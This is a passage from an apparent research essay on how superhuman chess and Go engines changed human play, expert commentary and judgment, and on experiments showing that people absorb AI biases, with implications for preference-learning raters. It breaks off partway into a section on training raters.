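The paper's introduction reports marked improvements at both times, but its results don't support this. On the main measure, accuracy (a percentage that chess websites also show users), the top 20 improved gradually from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, without a jump. Only the juniors improved suddenly, around 1999. The neural-network engines had no visible effect on the top players, whose scores fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits or playing from home during the pandemic may have caused the drop. Seniors improved late in the period, but their improvement began before the new engines were available, and their data are sparse.

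The top players' accuracy and the strength of the best available engine have a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because both rose over the same decades, as did access to the internet and to databases of games. From the mid-1990s to 2010, the share of moves on which the top 20 matched the engine rose by only about 2%. Strittmatter's team had found a rise of more than 8% in a narrower group, the world champions and their opponents.

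Magnus Carlsen's record shows that playing more like an engine does not automatically raise a player's score. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become a very different player. He began to give up pieces for long-term advantages more often, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss. His scores in 2018 and 2019 were among the best of his career but below his 2012–2013 peak.

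Go players probably had more to learn than chess players, because Go engines became superhuman abruptly. Chess engines already led the best humans by about 700 Elo points, and neural networks added fewer than 30, according to Bilalić and colleagues.

Players had little to copy from earlier chess computers. Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI* (2023), used the fact that these machines became available at different times in different places, reaching Western Europeans in 1977 but Soviet players only in 1989. The computers helped players improve because they could stand in for scarce human training partners. Choi and colleagues point out that the machines gave one move and nothing else, and that only players weaker than the machine benefited. Practice against a program can therefore make people better without giving them its evaluations to memorize, though this doesn't show how professional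 Go players used their programs.

### Testing for imitation

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization alone could explain the improvement in Go. They reasoned that if players had only memorized the engine's moves, their other moves would be no better than before. The team removed the roughly 40% of moves in the archive that matched KataGo's choice and found that the quality of the rest had still risen after 2016.

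This test can show improvement among the moves that differ from the engine's even when players have only memorized engine moves. Suppose ten moves from before the engines all differ from KataGo's choice. Five come from a common corner position and lose 6 points each, and five come from elsewhere and lose 2 points each, for an average loss of 4. Players then memorize KataGo's move for the corner. Those five moves now match the engine, so the test excludes them, and the average loss among the rest is 2, even though nobody plays any better outside that corner.

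A memorized move can also pass the filter. Professionals studied with several engines, and a move that Leela Zero ranks first may be a close second for KataGo. The test would count it as the player's own idea.

The team also found that quality rose in moves 21 to 50. If players had only memorized openings, the improvement should have been confined to about the first 20 moves. By move 21, 99% of games have departed from every earlier game in the archive, so players can't be reciting a memorized answer to the exact position.

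In its last check on move quality, the team examined how players replied to surprises. When both players have followed a line that the engine recommends and one of them leaves it, the other's reply is no longer part of the memorized sequence. These replies also got better after 2016.

The team ran two similar checks on novelty. The first found that novel moves came earlier in the game after 2016 even when they differed from KataGo's choice. For the second, the team had AI play against itself, added 600,000 of the resulting moves to the archive as if they dated from just before AlphaGo, and counted the novel moves again. If professionals had taken their novelties from engines, many should no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed. But a sample of that size can't include every line that players explored at home, so some borrowed ideas would still have looked original.

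*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a reanalysis by the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, rejects all of the team's arguments against memorization on the ground that they rest on a misunderstanding of how it works. In Go, a whole board can be new while each corner contains a pattern that both players have studied for weeks, so a professional may still be playing a memorized sequence at move 30. Even an opponent's surprising move may be familiar. Study tools let players try out an opponent's likely mistakes and see the engine's answers, and a well-prepared player has learned many of them.

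The tests make it unlikely that players were just reciting whole engine games from the first move, but they don't distinguish a better understanding of Go from a large stock of memorized local patterns and replies. The 2023 team concluded only that memorization can't be the sole explanation, which remains reasonable despite most of these objections.

### The game after move 60

Vazquez Nuñez's main objection is that players improved only before move 60, when they can reproduce what they have memorized. If they understood the engine's moves, they should also play better on their own in the middle of the game, where most games are decided. Vazquez Nuñez argues that they don't, so there is no evidence that they understand what they copy.

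The 2023 data can't show whether players improved or only moved closer to the engine, because they stop at move 60. The team chose this limit because earlier research had found that players learned mostly in the first part of the game. The team reports improvement only up to move 50.

The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues also covers later moves, and its results there support the objection. The gap for moves 51 to 140 was about the same after the open-source engines appeared as before AlphaGo. With roughly 6,300 games, a middle-game gain as large as the 0.278 points in the opening would probably have been visible, even given how widely the scores vary.

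Choi and colleagues also extended their comparison of younger and older players to later moves. The younger group's extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. With no extra gain after move 30, the longer average would have been 0.034. About two-thirds of the total therefore came in the first 30 moves, and the other 150 averaged about 0.02 points each. That later gain could all have come before move 60.

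So the objection is probably right that measured quality rose little, if at all, after the opening. But players could have improved without raising the score, so a flat score doesn't show that they understood nothing.

One reason is that a mistake lowers win probability more in a close game. If win probability follows the same S-shaped curve as Elo ratings, an error that lowers it by 5 percentage points when the chances are even would lower it by only about 2 for a player who is 90% likely to win. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close at move 60. The same middle-game errors would then reduce win probability more than they used to, and players would have to improve just to keep their scores level. Bilalić and colleagues chose accuracy as their main measure because losing two pawns' worth of advantage is a serious blunder in a balanced position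 but almost irrelevant in a decided one.

The positions may also have become harder. The research on strategic tension described earlier found that professionals now maintain more positions in which the outcome in one area depends on many others. If their mistakes stay the same size in more complicated positions, they have improved.

To check both possibilities, researchers could compare equally close and complex middle-game positions from before and after 2017, but none of these studies did. Choi and colleagues favor another explanation for the lack of improvement after the opening. Players can learn the most from an engine early in the game, when there are more possible moves and they are harder to judge. Shin and colleagues add that middle-game positions may have too little in common for anyone to draw general lessons from them. If so, players may have understood the engine's openings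 quite well and still gained little they could use later.

### Game results as an outside check

Because an engine sets the score, better scores may not go with winning. Shin and colleagues checked this by comparing winners with losers over the first 150 moves of their games. The winners' moves had an average gap of 3.43 points and the losers' moves 3.88. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between moves, at 0.084 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The study's rank test implies that a randomly chosen move by a winner would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen move by a loser about 53% of the time.

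Each player makes 75 of the first 150 moves, so a difference of 0.45 points per move adds up to about 34 points. But this total follows almost automatically from how the score works. A player's win probability rises only when his opponent's mistakes reduce it by more than his own do. The winner goes from about 50% to 100%, so if the engine's estimates are consistent, his mistakes must have lost fewer points in total than the loser's.

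The comparison confirms that by move 150 the engine's evaluation usually predicted the winner. This matters because it connects the engine's judgments to the results of games, which are outside the engine. But it doesn't show that the fall in the gap after 2017 made anyone stronger. The comparison pools winners and losers from all years, and it would give much the same result if players had memorized every good move.

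Comparing results over time does not solve the problem either, because professionals' results against each other don't change if they all improve together. Tournament results from 2019 could look just like those from 2015 even if every player had become much stronger.

Game results can still show whether some players gained more than others. Choi and colleagues report that younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019, which means their Elo advantage grew from about 22 points to about 60. This fits the finding that younger players' moves improved more. But the team grouped players by their age in February 2017 and kept the groups the same throughout, so the younger players' lead might have grown without engines as they gained experience and some of the older ones passed their peak. In a regression that adjusts for other differences,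 the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, and the team attributes about 19% of that rise to better opening moves.

Even a clean result of this kind would show only that the younger players had become stronger, not how, because players can also win games by memorizing openings.

Games against opponents of fixed strength could at least measure everyone's level. The closest example so far is Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026. He started every game with two handicap stones, losing one and winning two.

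This suggests that the best human player is now around two stones weaker than the engine, but the estimate is very rough, because two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The match also can't show how much he has improved, because there is no earlier match to compare it with. KataGo dates from 2019, so no professional could have played it before engines changed how people study. If professionals played the same frozen version of an engine every year, at the same handicap, their results would show any rise in the general level without an engine grading their moves.

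## How experts' spoken judgments of good play changed

Chess commentators, much like raters, judge the quality of what someone or something else has produced. Commentary is therefore a closer parallel to preference learning than game records are. It is also harder to study, because a spoken verdict has no score and the same words can reflect different judgments.

### Chess commentary with and without an engine

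In *When machines take over* (2025), the sociologist Fabian Anicker assembled the largest collection of such verdicts. He analyzed about 271 hours of transcribed commentary from five world championships and six Candidates Tournaments between 2013 and 2024. The commentators usually worked in teams of two or three titled players. Anicker had 14 hours of coverage for 2013 and 24 to 30 hours for each of the other events, drawn from four or five randomly chosen videos per event. He couldn't get transcripts for the world championships that he lists under 2016 and 2017, so the championship coverage has a gap just before neural-network engines reached chess.

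The transcripts run to 2.2 million words. Anicker searched them with word sketches, which list the words that typically accompany a keyword in each grammatical role. His keywords included "engine", "computer" and "human", and he used the sketches to choose which passages to read. He also spent three years following chess forums, interviews and online videos. His conclusions therefore rest mostly on close reading, supported by a few counts.

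In 2013 the commentators chose to work without engines. They told viewers they wanted to give the human perspective, and suggested that people at home switch off their computers to understand what the players were going through. Engines were already much stronger than any grandmaster, so a viewer running one at home could see immediately when a commentator had misjudged a position. But when broadcasts showed the engine's best move, Anicker writes, the coverage tended to become all about whether the player would find it.

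The 2014 world championship introduced a compromise that became standard, an evaluation bar next to the board that shows viewers and commentators how far the engine's score favors White or Black but not which move it recommends. When a player blunders, the bar swings, and the commentators have to work out why. According to Anicker, they now usually start from the bar when they assess a position, and they immediately withdraw or soften a verdict that conflicts with it. He describes the commentator and the bar as a single hybrid, in which the engine supplies the verdict and the human tries to explain it. The equivalent in preference learning would be to show raters a reward model's score beside each answer and then ask for their own opinion.

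Anicker thinks the decisive change came later, with neural-network engines. Before them, a grandmaster could still add long-term planning and a feel for the position to the engine's calculations. Afterward, he argues, engines became the only recognized authority on which moves are good. A former challenger for the world title made a similar point on air in 2024, saying that ten years earlier they would have happily used an ordinary laptop and human knowledge against a supercomputer, but that they now weren't sure a human partner would add anything even to a supercomputer.

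The corpus is weak evidence for when this happened. Its only coverage without engines, about 5% of the hours, is from 2013, when engines had already surpassed people. Anicker also doesn't count how often commentators retracted a verdict or stood by one that the bar contradicted. The way they talked about engines changed little over the period. Their most common phrase, used 158 times, was that the engine or the computer "says" something, and they also described it as thinking, liking or wanting things. Anicker's case therefore depends on how much weight commentators gave these supposed opinions.

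### Accuracy as a public standard

Chess players did change how they use one word, "accuracy." According to Anicker, they didn't speak of a game's accuracy until a few years ago. It means how closely the moves follow an engine's preferred lines, and a game that never departs from them scores 100%. Similarly, people sometimes define a "mistake" as a move that slightly lowers the engine's evaluation and a "blunder" as one that lowers it more.

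Anicker sees this as perhaps the clearest sign that people and engines have switched roles. Chess masters used to help programmers write engines' evaluation rules, but now they take their own standards from the engines. Anicker cites the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer, who considers historical games too inaccurate to be relevant to current practice.

In chess, accuracy means closeness to one program's evaluation rather than closeness to the truth, as in ordinary speech. The evaluation is usually a good substitute because engines are so much stronger than people, but it can change with each new generation of engines. Newer engines rate early advances of the h-pawn more highly than older ones did, for example, so a 2015 game with such an advance could be more accurate by today's measure than it was in 2015.

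When commentators praise a move that the engine doesn't rate highly, they often qualify the praise. Anicker found "practically speaking" 24 times and "from a human point of view" 5 times. He takes this as a sign that people no longer count as authorities on objective quality. Across the whole corpus, though, the first phrase appears on average once every 11 hours and the second once every 54 hours. Without a breakdown by year, the counts can't show that either phrase became more common. Long before there were strong engines, chess players also spoke of "practical chances", meaning moves that set the opponent difficult problems even if perfect play would refute them.

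### Deferring to the engine or changing one's mind

Commentators who start from the bar may have adopted the engine's standard as their own. Alternatively, they may defer to it as a better-informed source while keeping a separate standard, as a doctor might accept a laboratory result that contradicts her own impression of a patient. A simple model helps to distinguish the two. Let e be the engine's evaluation, h the evaluation that a commentator would give without seeing the bar, and w the weight the commentator puts on the bar, between 0 and 1. The evaluation given on air is then

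we + (1 − w)h.

In this invented example, the commentator would once have said White was ahead by 1.0 pawns. The bar shows an equal position, and the commentator now says White is ahead by 0.2.

| What changed | w | h | Verdict with the bar | Verdict without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only deference | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Only the standard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

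Commentators give the same verdict on air in all three cases. Because the evaluation bar became standard in 2014, later commentary can't show what the same people would have said without it. Telling the cases apart would require hiding the bar, asking the commentators about unfamiliar positions, and comparing their answers with verdicts they gave before they had worked with it. The difference matters for preference learning because hiding the AI's opinion would restore the original judgment of a rater who merely defers to it, but not of one whose standard has changed.

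A few of the passages Anicker quotes suggest deference. In 2024 one commentator called some weaknesses in a position "quite ugly just on the eye", but admitted being unable to explain them. Another said that a move isn't necessarily wrong just because "we frown upon" it, and credited the "silicon overlords" with opening up new ideas. Both commentators still had their own reactions, and the second had learned not to trust them too much. But Anicker chose the passages to illustrate his argument, and contact with engines may already have shaped what looked ugly.

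A commentary on Go comes closer to the missing test, because the experts gave their verdict before they knew the program's. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan Hui, a former European champion who consulted for DeepMind, joined two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, to analyze a game that AlphaGo had played against itself. Partway through, the two champions called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favor. Fan then told them that AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at only 51.5%. They sighed and said that in professional games a player often feels sure of a huge advantage that disappears after a few soft moves.

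Zhou was less willing to defer to AlphaGo on a different move. White had skipped an extension that professionals would normally consider essential and had invaded elsewhere. Fan thought that AlphaGo might be right, but Zhou insisted, "If it were me, I would have extended." He didn't contest the program's estimate of who was ahead, but he kept his own opinion about what to play. This is reasonable, since the best move for Zhou also depends on which positions he can handle. White won after AlphaGo's estimate had swung to 56% for Black and back. White could have won from either a large lead or a tiny one, so the result doesn't show who had judged the position better.

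### The early 3-3 invasion

Go players often claim a corner by placing a stone on its 4-4 point. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets the corner territory, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall helps in later fights and in enclosing territory nearby, an advantage Go players call influence. The value of the invasion therefore depends on how much the wall is worth. Professionals considered the wall worth far more than the corner early in the game, when most of the board is empty.

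Go teachers used to tell students not to invade the corner early at the 3-3 point. "The teacher would never allow you to play a '3-3 point' so early," the professional Xu Ying recalled while commentating on a match in May 2017, as quoted in The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). The article also quotes Yang Rong, a retired player, who said that young players had all tried moves like AlphaGo's but their teachers had scolded them for it. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, for the European Go Federation, that an early invasion would until then "undoubtedly" have met with ridicule. Players used it only when the normal ways of approaching the corner were bad, for instance because the opponent already had stones on both sides.

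Then AlphaGo, playing online as Master, made the early invasion during its winning streak around the start of 2017. Lin identifies two examples, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and move 29 against Gu Zihao. The World of Chinese reported that Master played the move regularly, but the American professional Michael Redmond also counted only two games. In the American Go Association's video commentary *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (AGA E-Journal, 2017), he called those invasions "shocking" because they contradicted what professionals thought they knew.

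AlphaGo played the move that teachers forbade but changed the sequence that followed, as Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* on DeepMind's website. In the textbook sequence, the invader finishes with two exchanges that make the corner secure but also strengthen the defender's wall. AlphaGo left these exchanges out, so its corner was slightly less secure and the wall was weaker. Lin calls the old habit a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence played the exchanges automatically. He adds that players still regarded the wall from the old sequence as far superior to the corner. They had therefore kept their verdict on that sequence and learned of a better one, which someone with entirely traditional views about walls and corners could accept.

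Their views about walls also began to change. The Chinese professional Li Zhe argued that the real purpose of the invasion was to deprive the 4-4 stone of its base, the space it needs to settle along the edge. This explanation was his own, since AlphaGo produced only moves, a limitation Lin regretted. In a game against Li Xuanhao in April 2017, Li Zhe invaded at move 7 and later played as if the wall were a target instead of an asset. By move 25, Lin writes, nobody could confidently say that the wall was stronger than the stones Li Zhe had placed around it.

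The world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, adopted the invasion fastest. For a while he used it in almost every official game, including one against Li Zhe, and built up a winning streak. In mid-May he invaded at move 6. A week later he tried it at move 7 against AlphaGo, imitating the program to see how it would deal with its own strategy, and lost by half a point. His winning streak is weak independent evidence that the move is good, because he wins most of his games anyway and, as Lin notes, his opponents were still inexperienced with the new positions.

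The invasion thus went from being ridiculed to being a favorite of the world's best player in less than five months. Professionals could not yet look up a superhuman engine's score for the move, because Leela Zero came out only that October. They judged it from a handful of AlphaGo's games, their own results and explanations such as Li Zhe's. Many no doubt gave it a chance because a program with 60 straight wins had played it. But they kept playing it against other people with no engine to consult, which shows that their own standard had changed.

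Redmond estimated that AlphaGo invaded early about 40 times in the 50 self-play games DeepMind published at the end of May. Resigning in Sente (2021), a Go strategy blog, calls the early invasion probably the most prominent change in strategy since AlphaGo and describes it as routine for professionals and amateurs.

The players' choices, their stated standards, and their knowledge of what happens after the invasion all changed, but their goal of winning did not. Some players also lost an old rule before they had a new one. Zhou Ruiyang said in Baker and Fan's article that "no move is impossible to play anymore", and Ke Jie said much the same. A rater in this position might become less consistent before starting to favor the system's style.

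The old standard also depended partly on authority. Yang's teachers had forbidden the moves, and Fan writes that players sometimes reject a move because they fear ridicule. Most professionals had presumably been taught that the early invasion was bad and never tested this themselves. In this case, AlphaGo's influence probably improved their feedback.

### What Lee Sedol doubted and what he lost

At the press conference after he lost his five-game match to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said its play had made him wonder "whether the Go moves I have known were the right ones", as Choe (2016) reported for The New York Times. But he also said that day that he didn't necessarily consider AlphaGo superior to him, according to Youkyung Lee (2016) in *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat*. Fan recalls that Lee Sedol later promised to stop relying on feeling and concentrate on precise calculation.

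In May 2017, Ke Jie told reporters that before AlphaGo he had thought he knew half of the truth about Go. He now put his knowledge at 2%, on a scale where knowing the basic rules counted as 1%.

Since retiring in 2019, Lee has spoken more about what he lost. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* summarizes his memoir, in which he acknowledges that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept people from considering. But he also complains that Go became "a game with a predetermined answer" and asks what role is left for a professional. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* quotes him saying that people have lost much of their awe at creativity and originality since AI arrived.

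His fullest explanation is in an August 2026 interview with the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 (연, 2026, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*). He said he had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answer, but that players now study from what amounts to an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the game, show others a direction and inspire them. Being a professional lost its meaning, he said, once he had to understand and follow AI instead.

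Lee also sees benefits. In *8 years later* (2024), written for Google's blog, he says that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he told a conference in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people improve as they understand and learn from AI. He compared the gap in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth.

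These statements are compatible, because engines can help people play better while taking away one of their reasons for playing. The rules of Go still reward only winning, but Lee had also wanted to discover what good play was, and engines put that goal out of his reach. His testimony therefore suggests that a game's rules do not protect all of its players' goals. However, he is one man who lost a famous match, explaining a career decision years later. Shin Jin-seo, who studies with an engine every morning, evidently still finds enough reason to compete.

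### When the engine's move looks natural

Detecting a cheat in online Go also requires someone to judge whether a move is too good for the person who played it. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, the Go teacher who argues that professionals haven't improved after move 60, began teaching at an online school in 2020 and soon faced this problem. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half of the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so regularly, even though the school's league had no ratings or prizes.

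In Vazquez Nuñez's experience, people usually underestimate how likely it is that a player cheated. The teacher thinks this is because they check suspicious games with an engine of their own and, after seeing the engine's move, decide that it was the natural one to play anyway.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a checker thinks that 10% of players cheat, and that a cheat would play a certain brilliant move 90% of the time. If an honest player would find it only 5% of the time, the probability that this player cheated is

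(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

After looking at the engine's analysis, the checker decides that an honest player would find the move 45% of the time. This lowers the probability of cheating to 18%, although the game hasn't changed.

This is a teacher's testimony, without counts or a comparison between people who checked with an engine and people who didn't. People might also hesitate for other reasons. Vazquez Nuñez describes accusations as socially damaging and often futile, so people may call a move natural just to avoid making one. Sometimes the move really is natural, since honest players match an engine's first choice fairly often.

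Even if the effect is real, the checkers' standard needn't have changed, because hindsight bias would produce the same verdict. People who know an answer tend to overestimate how easily they or anyone else would have reached it without help. A checker with this bias has the same idea of good play as before, but misjudges how hard this particular move was to find. If the checker's standard had changed, similar moves would also seem natural in new positions, before the checker looked at any engine. To test this, researchers could ask players how likely an honest opponent would be to find various moves, and show them the engine's choice for only half of the positions. Hindsight bias should raise the estimates for only that half. If players also gave higher estimates for the other half after months of studying with engines than they had at the beginning, that would suggest a change in their standard,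 or in how well they expected others to play.

Recognizing a good move is also much easier than finding one, just as following a mathematical proof is easier than constructing one. With 50 stones on a Go board, a player has to choose among roughly 310 empty points. Someone looking at an engine's recommendation has to consider only one and already knows that a superhuman program chose it, so agreeing requires hardly any skill. A fair test of recognition would mix the engine's move with several plausible alternatives and hide which one the engine chose.

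Strong players can have the same trouble when they no longer have the engine's answers. Anicker describes chess professionals who memorize engine lines without fully understanding them and make mistakes soon after an opponent deviates. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called this disconnect "terrible". Raters, however, never have to find the answer themselves. A model could change which answers they recognize as good without making them better at writing one, and nothing in their work would show this.

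Asking people whether they are using their own judgment or an engine's may not help much. Students who admitted to Vazquez Nuñez that they had used an engine consistently said they had kept artistic control of their games. They saw the engine as a tool for expressing ideas they already had.

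## Experiments on how exposure to AI changes human judgment

Unlike game records, experiments can show how people would have judged without AI, because researchers decide at random who sees its output. Researchers can also ask for a person's opinion before revealing the AI's, and keep asking after the AI is gone. Several such experiments show that people pick up an AI's errors and repeat them in new cases. There is much less evidence on how long this lasts, or on whether it extends to people's taste in writing.

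### Picking up a program's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of 12 faces, each shown for half a second, looked "more sad" or "more happy" on average. Each answer was correct for exactly half of the sets. The first 50 participants chose "more sad" slightly too often, 53.08% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65.33% of new sets.

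Another 50 people then worked alongside the network. They first judged 150 sets alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Their initial answers matter most because they gave each one before seeing the network's answer to that set. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. It averaged 56.3% overall, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d) over when they judged alone.

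These participants gave their verdicts before seeing the network's, unlike chess commentators with an evaluation bar in view. They may still have been guessing what the network would choose, since its answer came right after theirs every time.

Three comparison groups, also of 50, help to explain the effect. The first saw other people's answers instead of the network's and showed no significant change. The second saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and its "more sad" share rose from 50.5% to 55.28%. The third saw human answers labeled as AI, and its share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. So the network influenced people partly because its answers were more lopsided than a person's and partly because people knew the answers came from an AI. People who rate a chatbot also know that they are reading an AI's work.

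The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. The labels were unrelated to the faces, so always guessing the more common one was the best strategy. A reward model doesn't have to exaggerate, because it can record a 53% preference as a small reward gap of 0.12. But optimization can then exaggerate the preference. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, that gap would turn an even split between two answers into 77% to 23%.

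Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but in the main experiment they did not train a second network on the changed answers to see whether the bias would keep growing.

Their next experiment tested whether exposure can also improve judgment. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person did 30 trials with each of three programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one was erratic but not biased. Again, people gave their own estimates first. Their estimates were 0.62 points too high at the start and 2.66 points too high with the biased program (d = 0.28), so they took on about 8% of its bias. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points (d = 0.32). Both effects were larger in follow-ups in which 50 people worked with a single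 program for five blocks.

Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence. Asking raters whether a model has changed their standards may therefore reveal little.

In both of these tasks the program kept offering answers to the question the person was working on. Raters more often just look at what an AI has made, as participants did in a third experiment. Glickman and Sharot had the image generator Stable Diffusion produce portraits of financial managers, and 85% of the portraits showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the AI's portraits for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then made the same kind of choice again. The share choosing the white man rose from 32.36% to 38.20%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it went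 from 28.42% to 27.28%. The changes in the two groups differed by about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46), with 100 participants in all.

This is good evidence that just looking at portraits can change a judgment, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the control group saw no portraits, and photographs of real managers in the same proportions might have had the same effect. Participants also judged what is likely rather than what is good, so they may have treated the portraits as information about who works in finance. Similarly, a rater could learn from a model's answers what chatbots usually write without liking it any better.

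### Errors that continue after the advice stops

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep an AI's bias when they later have to work alone. In a simulated medical diagnosis task, participants saw images of dark and light cells and learned to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule, but the logic is the same.) After they had practiced until they could apply the rule, some of them saw a label from a fictitious AI above each image. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, which the AI always called positive. This mistake was fairly obvious, and participants who never saw the AI's labels rarely made it.

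In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone (d = 0.59). The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a phase without the AI. The table shows the share of problem samples that each group misclassified.

| Experiment | Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
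|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

In experiment 2, the gap between the groups shrank from 29 to 13 points when the AI was removed, so a little under half of its effect remained. In experiment 3, the errors hardly fell after the AI was removed, and doing the task alone first didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. Noticing the mistakes didn't reliably protect people either. In experiment 2, 58% of those who worked with the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did about 81% of participants in experiment 3.

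The phase without the AI also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labeled. In experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for those who had not (d = 0.37). In experiment 3, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65 (d = 0.61). Participants had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular images.

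Participants may have changed their standard by moving their cutoff. The AI in effect drew the line between 30% and 40% dark cells instead of at 50%, and someone who adopted its line would call an evenly split sample positive. But the AI had also called at least two-thirds of all samples positive, so participants may just have learned that "positive" was the better guess when in doubt. Vicente and Matute suggest that people made errors because they had stopped examining the images closely and needed time to start again, but inattention alone would not explain why their answers on the evenly split samples leaned the AI's way.

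Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but their participants moved on to the unassisted phase within the same session. A medical case suggests that something similar happens at work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a report by Kwong and colleagues on clinicians who unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong's team believes the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. The report is a case study, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change. The paper itself found that warning people about AI error reduces the bias they acquire, which fits Glickman and Sharot's result that the label "AI" adds to a program's influence.

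### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An AI's standard can also be better than a person's, and researchers may then want to teach it to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do this at the highest level of chess. They searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They turned each remaining pattern, which they call a concept, into a set of chess puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

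Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted a first set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterward.

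In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, while the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster called the idea clever. After finding none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept, the same player found two in the four new ones.

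The scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence that the players improved on these puzzles.

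It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. None of them, for comparison, practiced on puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions or studied solutions unrelated to the concepts. The researchers did test the weaker version of AlphaZero on unrelated material, and it learned much more from the concept puzzles than from random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the human players may simply have realized that the answers would be strange, but they think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

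The scores were also based only on AlphaZero's evaluations, so, like match rates in Go, they can't distinguish better play from closer imitation of AlphaZero. This is less of a problem for chess than for essays, because a grandmaster can check the concrete lines behind AlphaZero's moves.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the new puzzles but chose another one. The researchers suspect that the players had learned the concept but still trusted more familiar strategies. If so, their wrong answers alone would not show what they had learned.

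### Training people to express preferences differently

Developers already influence raters deliberately through instructions and training. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods could make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. They wanted to change how people turn a goal into a choice without changing the goal.

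Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. It lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these scores before comparing pairs of short paths. There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. *Partial return* adds up the points scored along each path. *Regret* measures how far each path falls short of the best possible play, taking into account where it leaves the vehicle.

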